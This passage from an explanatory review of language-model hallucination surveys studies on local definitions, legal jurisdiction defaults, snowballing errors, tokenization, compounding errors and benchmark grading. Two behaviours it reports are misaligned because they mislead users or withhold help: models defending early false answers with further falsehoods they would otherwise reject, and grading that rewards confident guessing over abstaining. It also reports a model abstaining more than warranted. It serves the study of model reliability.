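| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| The source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| An explanation that a model drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
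| DeepSeek's own explanation, written without the source | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

DeepSeek's own explanation changed many answers but introduced almost as many errors as it fixed. Some of the gain from the source's definition could have come from wording it shared with the correct option, so Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where word overlap did not point to any option. Accuracy on those questions was 61.7% with no added text, 91.1% with the source's definition and 54.4% with DeepSeek's own explanation.

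Definitions helped less in real contracts. On 1,500 questions from CUAD, a collection of 510 commercial contracts, definitions raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. They fixed 163 of its 320 errors but turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Definitions often refer to other parts of the contract, and one question depended on a redacted exhibit. On a separate set of 671 questions built around the definitions, the contract's own wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. A definition may be enough when a question depends only on it, but many contract questions also involve other clauses.

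Contrastive decoding reduced overshadowing but did not help on 1,200 contract questions, where one version lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%. The method can only give more weight to text in the prompt, and searching the contracts often failed to put the relevant definition there. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments, only 29–44% of the sets of passages included it.

The study's main weakness is that models drafted most of the questions and answer keys. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each of four sources. Both models supported the key for 18 of the questions about the made-up vocabulary, 13 about contracts, 5 about a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation, and 3 about the jargon of Reddit communities. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions, chosen mainly because the models had disagreed, and judged 14 invalid or unsupported by the source.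 The results for the made-up vocabulary are therefore the most reliable, and Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and cryptocurrency results as exploratory.

The error rates also do not show how often users encounter the problem, since Wu and Xiao wrote the questions to test borderline cases of definitions. Definitions made little difference on existing tests, changing scores by at most 0.3 points for finding clauses in contracts and 1.1 points for judging whether a statement follows from a contract.

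### A small model that ranks hard questions

An organization that wants to test a model on its own documents can use a much smaller model to choose the questions. Wu and Xiao gave Qwen2.5-7B each question without the definition and recorded the probability $p(a^*)$ that it assigned to the right answer $a^*$. The difficulty score is:

$$R = 1 - p(a^*)$$

If the small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.15, R is 0.85. The score ranked larger models' errors well, with an AUROC of 0.848 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.809 for GPT-6-astra. Wu and Xiao also scored 6,529 contract questions and divided them into five bands by score. GPT-5.6-terra was wrong on 1.0% of the questions it answered from the lowest band and 52.3% of those from the highest. The top two bands held 23% of the questions and an estimated 66% of the errors, so a reviewer could start with the questions in those bands.

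Calculating the score requires knowing the right answer, so it cannot be used to warn someone who is waiting for one. The score is also not specific to local meanings. It detected DeepSeek's errors even better when words had their usual meaning, with an AUROC of 0.921, though there were only 21 such errors.

### Ambiguous words and jargon

A word with two established senses causes less trouble when the sentence shows which one applies. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". They used three open models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters. The vectors for the two uses of "bear" differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the late ones, but the models' next-token predictions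 kept diverging.

Scott and colleagues then moved late-layer vectors from one sentence to another. About 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched the sentence the vector came from. The vectors therefore still encoded the distinction, even though they looked more similar by the usual measure, the angle between them. This could be a problem for search systems that use the angle to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

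The study does not show how often models confuse senses, because the researchers kept only pairs whose predictions already differed. Some of the pairs are also weak tests. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a model that reads from left to right processes "bank" before "river", so any difference at that word from the "bank" in the other sentence must come from the other sentence's earlier words.

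Specialist jargon often gives a familiar word a technical sense, as when doctors write "tears" for damage to a muscle. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) tested whether further training on medical text helps with such terms. They compared the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version trained this way. In one task, the models read a term in a clinical note and chose its definition from five options. In the other, they judged whether a layperson would understand the term.

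| Task | General-purpose model | Medical model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Recognize jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The gap on definitions is too small to be conclusive. The two models made opposite errors in recognizing jargon. Of the 368 terms that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary words that it labelled as jargon, such as "elevated". The model seems to have responded more to the clinical setting than to the word. Of the 197 terms that only the general model got wrong, 196 were jargon that it labelled as ordinary, including "dressings" and "compression".

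Keng and Sun suggest that the general model took "dressings" in the culinary sense, although the note was about surgery. But the model may have judged the word easy because many patients know what a wound dressing is, so the task does not establish which sense it used. In the definition task, which is better evidence about meaning, the general model was wrong about a quarter of the time.

Medical training had mostly given more weight to parts of the network that already responded to jargon. When Keng and Sun adjusted the weights of the medical model's components, its score for recognizing jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. They also found nine components in the general model that were among the best at recognizing both medical and materials-science jargon, but not among the best on an ordinary reading test. Models may have a general signal for specialized vocabulary, though recognizing a word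 as technical does not supply its meaning. The comparison covers only one pair of small models, and UltraMedical's training differed from the general model's in more than subject matter.

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked six models to judge definitions from software engineering. The models were much better at detecting mistakes than at accepting correct definitions. Sometimes they invented a requirement, and sometimes they failed to notice that a crucial one was missing. The second error is a form of flattening, because a definition without that requirement covers more than it should. Ejaz and colleagues suspect that the models learn superficial links between terms, which help them notice a word that is out of place but not a missing requirement.

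### The same facts under three laws

Legal systems often use similar terms for different rules. For example, when a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the legal effect of the contract depends on where the purchase is made. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may require the consent of the minor's legal representative, beforehand or afterwards. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,149 questions on cases like this, covering 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law.

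Each set of facts appears in three kinds of task. In the single-law task, the model must choose the right conclusion under one named law, such as California's. In the combination task, each option gives a conclusion for each of the three places, and the model must choose the option that gets all three right. In the matching task, the model must assign a conclusion from a pool to each place.

The models also had to cite the legal sources that support their conclusions. Citation F1 combines two shares, the share of the model's citations that are correct and the share of the required citations that it gave. Suppose a question about the membership requires two provisions, and the model cites one of them along with an irrelevant one. Both shares are one half, so the F1 is 0.5. The benchmark's combined score, Grounded Joint, counts citations only when the conclusion is right:

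$$\text{GJ} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n]\cdot \text{F1}_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the model's conclusion $\hat{y}_n$ matches the correct one $y_n$ and 0 otherwise. The membership answer adds 0.5 to the sum if the conclusion is right and nothing otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of the conclusions before the slash and the citation F1 after it, both in percent.

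| Model | Single law | Combination | Matching | GJ, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 / 60.6 | 98.7 / 52.1 | 86.9 / 51.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 / 60.6 | 99.6 / 49.8 | 71.8 / 48.2 | 34.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 / 67.9 | 99.1 / 46.5 | 62.7 / 50.1 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 / 60.0 | 98.1 / 39.3 | 43.7 / 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 / 46.1 | 99.1 / 49.7 | 40.5 / 24.4 | 21.5 |
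| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 / 55.0 | 86.6 / 41.2 | 30.4 / 27.4 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 / 52.2 | 97.0 / 29.7 | 27.6 / 25.8 | 8.0 |

Wrong citations were common even when the conclusions were right. In the single-law task, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right conclusion every time, but its citation F1 was only 46.1%, so its correct answers often cited a wrong provision or left out a relevant one.

Wrong conclusions appeared mainly in the matching task. The combination task is easier because a model that can identify one jurisdiction's rule can eliminate every option that misstates it. Llama-3.3-70B's results suggest that it mixed up the laws. It assigned the right conclusion to California 77.8% of the time, to Germany 66.0% and to China 42.4%, but got all three right only 27.6% of the time.

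GPT-5.6's low score is harder to interpret. It was right about each place roughly half the time and about all three 43.7% of the time, so it got none of them right on at least four questions in ten. A model that only swapped the Chinese and German rules would still be right about California. Part of GPT-5.6's low score may therefore have another cause, such as how it laid out its answers. Gemini's scores show the same pattern.

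The high scores also partly reflect how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and gave consistent citations. This removed many questions that such models would get wrong. Lawyers then reviewed the remaining questions, which makes the answer keys more trustworthy than ones checked only by models.

Giving the models relevant laws from a search improved some of their conclusions but raised the combined score only slightly. Further training of small models on CrossLex questions improved their citations much more. Someone comparing several places may get better answers by asking about each one separately, since every model did far better with one named law than when it had to distinguish three.

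### Three causes and their remedies

Flattening between fields has at least three causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The usual meaning wins | On a gaming forum, a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the group | Supply the source's own definition |
| The boundary is never stated | A question about tax names no country | State the place, or have the model ask for it |
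| The model lacks the rule | A question concerns one state's tenancy law | Supply the text of the law |

The causes can overlap. In the distribution agreement, the usual meaning of "Trademarks" was too broad and the reporting clause did not state the boundary, so the model needed the definition and the list in Exhibit A. Wu and Xiao draw a similar distinction, but they did not sort their questions by cause, so nobody knows how common each cause is.

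When a user does not name a country, a model may infer one from the language of the question. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. With no further instruction, models developed in the United States gave only US rules in 29.2% of their answers to the English prompts. Most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. For the Chinese prompts, 42.9% of the answers gave only Chinese rules.

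The pattern became stronger when Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer. Across all seven models, 74.5% of answers to English prompts then used US rules, and 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. Models developed in China also favoured US rules when answering in English, so the developer's country does not explain the default. Asking for a single answer can remove the comparison that shows users the law varies.

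Someone in Germany who asks in English about unemployment insurance could get a fluent description of the US system. Naming Germany in the question specifies which system the user means. If the user does not name a place, Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask for one or begin by stating which country its answer covers. They did not test whether these changes help users. They recorded which country each answer assumed but did not assess whether it described that country's law correctly.

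A model that does not know the local rule can get the law wrong even when the prompt names the place. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2024 test of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 everyday legal problems, each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to cite a specific provision and summarize it, and lawyers compared the summaries with the law. Across the three models, 45% of answers were wrong for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, including minor errors such as a reference to a neighbouring subsection. Serious errors affected 24%, 37% and 46% of answers, respectively.

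The models almost always cited a real law, but often the wrong part of it. One answer said a defendant who fails to appear in court could be arrested under a section of a New South Wales act that lets offenders challenge the cancellation of their parole. The models were wrong all 32 times they cited the state's tenancy act, compared with 39.4% of the answers that cited Australia's federal employment act. Curran and colleagues suspect that smaller jurisdictions appear less often in training data, but they could not inspect the data. Newer models probably know more of these rules, so the gap between jurisdictions is more informative than the error rates.

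Repeated sampling worked better here than for redefined words. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer appeared word for word. The more often it appeared, the less likely it was to be wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The model may therefore lack the rule if its answer keeps changing. With redefined words, though, a consistent answer does not show that the model has the document's definition.

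## What writing one token at a time adds

A model that produced a whole answer at once would still have to guess Ilse Varnholt's birthday. According to OpenAI's preprint, the lower bound on errors applies to any model fitted to the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts the next word. Writing word by word doesn't limit what a model can express, because the product formula given earlier can break any probability distribution over whole texts into next-word probabilities. The preprint compares word-by-word generation to human speech, which is also produced one word at a time.

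But computation is deliberately left out of this argument, and according to the preprint, a particular design can add further errors. Today's assistants choose each token after a limited amount of computation and cannot delete it afterwards. They also learn from text that runs in one direction and is split into chunks larger than letters.

### The first word of an answer

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 said no. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce snowballing, in which a model makes an early mistake and then supports it with further falsehoods that it would otherwise reject.

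"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Most people would need several steps to work out an answer, but GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and GPT-3.5 98.40% of the time, before writing any reasoning. Once "No" is in the text, an explanation of why the answer is no becomes the most probable continuation.

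| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 39.9% | 16.6% |
| Own false claims recognised in a new conversation | 67.4% | 87.0% |

Tossing a coin would have scored 50%. GPT-4 did worse because all the numbers were prime and none of the senators or routes existed, so a model that leaned towards the wrong answer could fail a whole set. The second row has a similar weakness, because all the claims the models checked were false and a model inclined to reject claims would do well. The experiment shows that a model can state something it would reject elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary questions.

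Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Raising the temperature made little difference. But a mistake in the reasoning can lead to later mistakes. In one answer, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then chose the one that did not exist. When GPT-4 still got a question wrong after reasoning, its answer contained a snowballed falsehood about 95% of the time.

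*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the claims in long answers from open models against the web. The table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on the claim before it. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | about 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | about 50% | 1.71 |

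The larger model does better in both situations, although the paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable. Its higher ratio is partly due to arithmetic, because a ratio that starts from 74% cannot exceed 1.35. Errors could also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by comparing claims within answers that contained both kinds, but a single answer can still have an easy part and a hard part.

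Unsupported claims also became more common as long answers went on. On one set of questions, the share of Qwen3-32B's claims that were unsupported rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end. For the smallest model, it rose from 63% to about 72%.

The model's uncertainty was little help in predicting the later errors, because its next-token probabilities spread out at the first unsupported claim but lost half of that added spread within one token. A larger model's predictions continued to disagree with the text for several tokens. When Chakrabarti used the larger model to steer the smaller one away from tokens where the two disagreed unusually strongly, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. Some of these errors therefore seem to depend on choices made during writing. But the larger model may also have contributed knowledge, although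 Chakrabarti tried to limit this by keeping the average disagreement constant.

### Practice on correct text only

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text that precedes it, never from its own earlier predictions. This method, called teacher forcing, is efficient because the network can process every position in a document in parallel (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). When the model answers a question, however, it must continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how it can lead to a cascade of errors.

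Suppose Ilse Varnholt was a composer but the model has just written that she was a chemist. Articles that introduce someone as a chemist usually go on to describe a laboratory or a discovery, and rarely say in the next sentence that the person was a composer. The model has therefore been trained on many more examples of elaborating on such a statement than of withdrawing it.

A model can still recover from a mistake, as the small Llama model did in its answer about the Oder. Fingscheidt and colleagues compare a language model to someone dictating a letter, who cannot take back a spoken word but can correct it in the next sentence.

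Developers can also give models the practice they lack in correcting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on examples that give a wrong solution, acknowledge the mistake and then give the right one. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own mistakes more directly, because the training program scores answers that the model wrote itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that errors in earlier turns of a conversation led to new ones in ordinary models but not in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Exposure to their own mistakes during training may be one reason for the difference.

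### Facts learned in one direction

Training a model on the sentence "Ilse Varnholt composed *Nachtfalter*" makes the title more probable after her name, but it does not necessarily make her name more probable after "*Nachtfalter* was composed by". A database that stored the pair could be searched by composer or by title, but a language model may be able to answer what Varnholt composed but not who composed *Nachtfalter*.

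This is known as the reversal curse, after a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues. GPT-4 was better at naming Tom Cruise's mother from his name than at naming her son from hers. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the effect to associations that run only in the order of the training text. That would fit the recall process that Geva and colleagues traced, in which early layers gather attributes at the subject's name, so those gathered at "Varnholt" don't help when the question starts with the opera.

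This problem affects famous facts less because different documents state them in different orders. If a rare fact appears in only one sentence, the wording of that sentence may determine which questions about the fact the model can answer.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

The word DEEPSEEK contains one D. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some of their answers were as high as 6 and 7.

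The model receives "DEEPSEEK" as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, each represented by a vector that does not list its letters. Krishnamurthy points out that a model learns how a token is spelled only if its training text spells words out. Numbers cause similar trouble. If 123 is one token but 124 is two, the model has no consistent set of digits for learning how to carry.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counted correctly. It wrote the word out one letter at a time and noted after each letter whether it was a D. This gave each letter its own place in the text, so the model could answer an easy question about each of the eight letters instead of a hard question about four tokens.

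Kalai and colleagues classify letter counting as a case of poor representation, like the trigram model's trouble with "her mind" and "his mind". The errors come from the size of the tokens, which often contain several letters, rather than from writing them in order. A model whose tokens were single letters would still predict one token at a time, but it would receive each letter separately.

### Whether errors compound

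If each step of an answer is right 99% of the time, an answer with 100 steps is entirely right only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this argument in 2023 to conclude that models which write one token at a time are doomed. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to calculate how many steps, $H$, a model with accuracy $p$ per step can complete with a success rate of $s$:

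$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

By the same arithmetic, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model manage outputs about ten times as long, so an improvement that looks tiny on short questions can matter a great deal on long tasks.

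Both readings assume that every step has the same chance of being wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects an error. If the steps are tokens, both readings also assume that only one sequence is right, although most questions can be answered correctly in many ways.

Snowballing means that errors are not independent, which can leave more answers free of them. If 100 answers have 100 steps each and 1% of steps are wrong, there are 100 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about 37 answers contain none. If ten answers contain ten errors each, the other 90 contain none. Correcting errors also helps. A model that repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and about 90% of its 100-step answers end up right.

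Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry little risk. They separate $k$ key tokens, such as facts and logical operators, from the rest of an answer of $n$ tokens:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the others. The paper cites a study which found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If 9 of an answer's 100 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.01%, the answer is right about 91% of the time.

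However, a single error rate equal to the average of the two would give the same 91%. Separating the tokens changes the predicted accuracy of long texts only if key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that they do, since even a book may depend on a limited number of decisions, but they have not measured this. If the share stayed at 9%, accuracy would still decline exponentially, but more slowly.

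On some tasks, accuracy falls faster than the simple exponential formula predicts. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines results from Dziri and colleagues, in which accuracy at multiplication dropped from 59% for three-digit numbers to 4% for four-digit ones. If each pair of digits counts as one step, the work grows from 9 steps to 16, and a constant error rate would have reduced accuracy only to about 39%. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also rejects the formula for long repetitive tasks. It models the sudden drop in accuracy as the result of errors at different positions reinforcing one another.

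Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable quantities, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on various repetitive tasks, with some exceptions. They offer this explanation as an alternative to the view that failures on long tasks show a collapse of reasoning.

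Models can complete much longer tasks when they reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to add the numbers for selected words. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add only a few numbers in one answer, while R1, which reasons first, could add more than 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Under the simple formula, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. These results date from September 2025, and the task was easy apart from its length, so they are weak evidence about long answers that depend on obscure facts.

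### Improbable answers and planning ahead

Even a question with one short correct answer can be hard for a model if that answer is unusual text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found that accuracy depended on how probable the task, the input and the correct output were. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, even though the decoding rule was the same.

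*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same sensitivity across a range of models and tasks, and explains it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the coded letters fit the right answer ten times as well as they fit an ordinary sentence, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common. The model then gives the ordinary sentence ten times the probability of the right answer. Overshadowing works in much the same way.

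This formula does not depend on the order in which text is written, despite the title of McCoy and colleagues' paper. A model that produced whole sentences at once could make the same error if it learned how common each sentence was. Reasoning helps by strengthening the evidence, since a model that decodes each letter separately has less need to rely on what sentences usually look like. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better than its predecessors but was still more accurate when the right answer was probable text.

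A model that writes one token at a time can still prepare later ones. In a March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the second line, and it then wrote a line ending with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". Next-token training can reward such planning because the right words in the middle of a line depend on the rhyme at its end.

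The study shows that a model can plan, but not that it does so reliably. The model needs to prepare only one familiar word for a rhyme, but it may need to compare many routes before it writes "Yes" or "No" to a question about flight connections.

### Generation, training and statistics

Researchers disagree about which part of the process causes the errors. Krishnamurthy describes hallucination as drifting into fluent but unsupported text during generation. Kalai and colleagues trace it to fitting a model to the distribution of text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning a task in the first place.

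They object that the compounding argument assumes an accurate next-token predictor that makes only occasional errors. If those errors were the only problem, a program could check the output, go back to the first error and try again. This would not help a model that had never learned to choose the right token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated such a failure with a route-finding puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model must write the route from the centre to a given goal at the end of one of them. Tracing the path back from the goal solves the puzzle easily. During training, though, the model is given the correct route so far, and after the first step there is only one link to follow. It can predict nearly every token by finding the next link, without using the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic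 but was responding to its trainer's cues.

Only the first step requires the model to look ahead, and once the model can predict the later steps without doing so, training on them no longer teaches it to look ahead. The researchers trained several models, including GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 puzzles until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size, the models did no better than picking a path at random, or about 20% accuracy with five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, most models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

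Two changes to training support this explanation. Models that learned to write the route backwards, starting from the goal, solved the puzzle even when trained from scratch. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct earlier steps with placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole route from the puzzle alone. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, but in most cases the models could not fit the training data.

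The three accounts mostly explain different errors. Changing the order of writing would not reveal a birthday that is missing from the training data, so the statistical bound still applies to that error. The bound cannot explain the failure on the route puzzle, because the puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it and changing the order made it learnable. Drift cannot explain that failure either, because the model goes wrong at the first step.

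It is less clear how much this training fault matters in large assistants. The experiments used small models that had to answer immediately, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result does not conflict with evidence that written reasoning makes hard tasks learnable. A model that first wrote out the path backward from the goal would already have the correct first step in its text when it began its answer.

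## Why later training leaves models guessing and sounding sure

An assistant could avoid many of the errors described so far by answering "I don't know". Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, so assistants can abstain at least sometimes. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most of the tests developers use to compare them give no credit for abstaining. Training on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers can also encourage guessing.

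### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model that guesses Ilse Varnholt's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The expected score of a guess is therefore about 0.003, slightly more than the 0 it would get for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any question graded this way. The model may be very unsure which answer the grader will accept, but the grader accepts at least one answer from a finite list. The probabilities that each answer is right therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero.

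The proof shows the best policy for earning points, but not that a model works this out for itself. However, developers use test scores to choose training data, designs and versions of a model, so they can end up choosing a version that guesses over one that abstains.

Test designers can remove the advantage by subtracting points for errors, as some school exams do. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score of a guess is:

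$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. The table shows the result for a model that is 60% sure.

| Penalty for an error | Expected score of guessing | Guess only if more than | Best choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% sure | Guess |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% sure | Guess |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% sure | Abstain |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, its expected score from guessing is 0.6, so it should abstain. This rule always favours the same choice as a 3-point penalty for wrong answers.

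No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but do not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### What popular benchmarks reward

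Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair answer with some issues, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An answer of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented one.

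Humanity's Last Exam also reports the gap between each model's stated confidence and its accuracy. This gap, called calibration error, was above 70% for most models. It does not measure hallucination, since a well-calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time.

The survey covers ten benchmarks that were prominent in mid-2025, which is a small sample. HELM contains hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as the right answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers and the public pay most attention to a few headline scores, so adding more specialized hallucination tests would change little. This is plausible, but the survey shows only what the tests reward, not how strongly those rewards influence what developers build.

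### Telling the model the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. To see how this affects the case for reducing hallucination, they tested four models on SimpleQA's short factual questions in February 2026.

In a simple method for reducing errors, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. The program returns the first answer if they are and "I don't know" if they aren't. The table shows the average score per question without this check before the slash and with it after the slash.

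| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

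The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowered it for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. It therefore removed about four wrong answers for each right one, compared with about two for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for both models.

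When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score in the table. With no penalty, however, the researchers used a version of the check in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and this raised accuracy by only one or two points. The experiment therefore shows that a system told the rule can use a second answer in whichever way that rule rewards, not that abstaining improves accuracy.

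Stating the rule also helps when comparing models. With no rule stated, o4-mini was more accurate on these questions than GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63% of them. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, compared with o4-mini's 20.2%. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It answered only about 9% of the extra questions correctly, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining when it should.

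Claude Opus 4.5 may have been too cautious. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. Without that instruction, it abstained on about a third of the questions, so it could have answered at least a quarter of those correctly.

Stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than abstaining on every question. To follow such a rule, a model needs a good estimate of its chance of being right, and these models overestimated theirs.

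This experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows that open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces errors. They did not train any models, so the experiment does not show that training with open rubrics would make a model more cautious when a user states no rule.

### How training on preferences changes confidence

Many developers also train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its scores then serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. A common formula for the reward model is:

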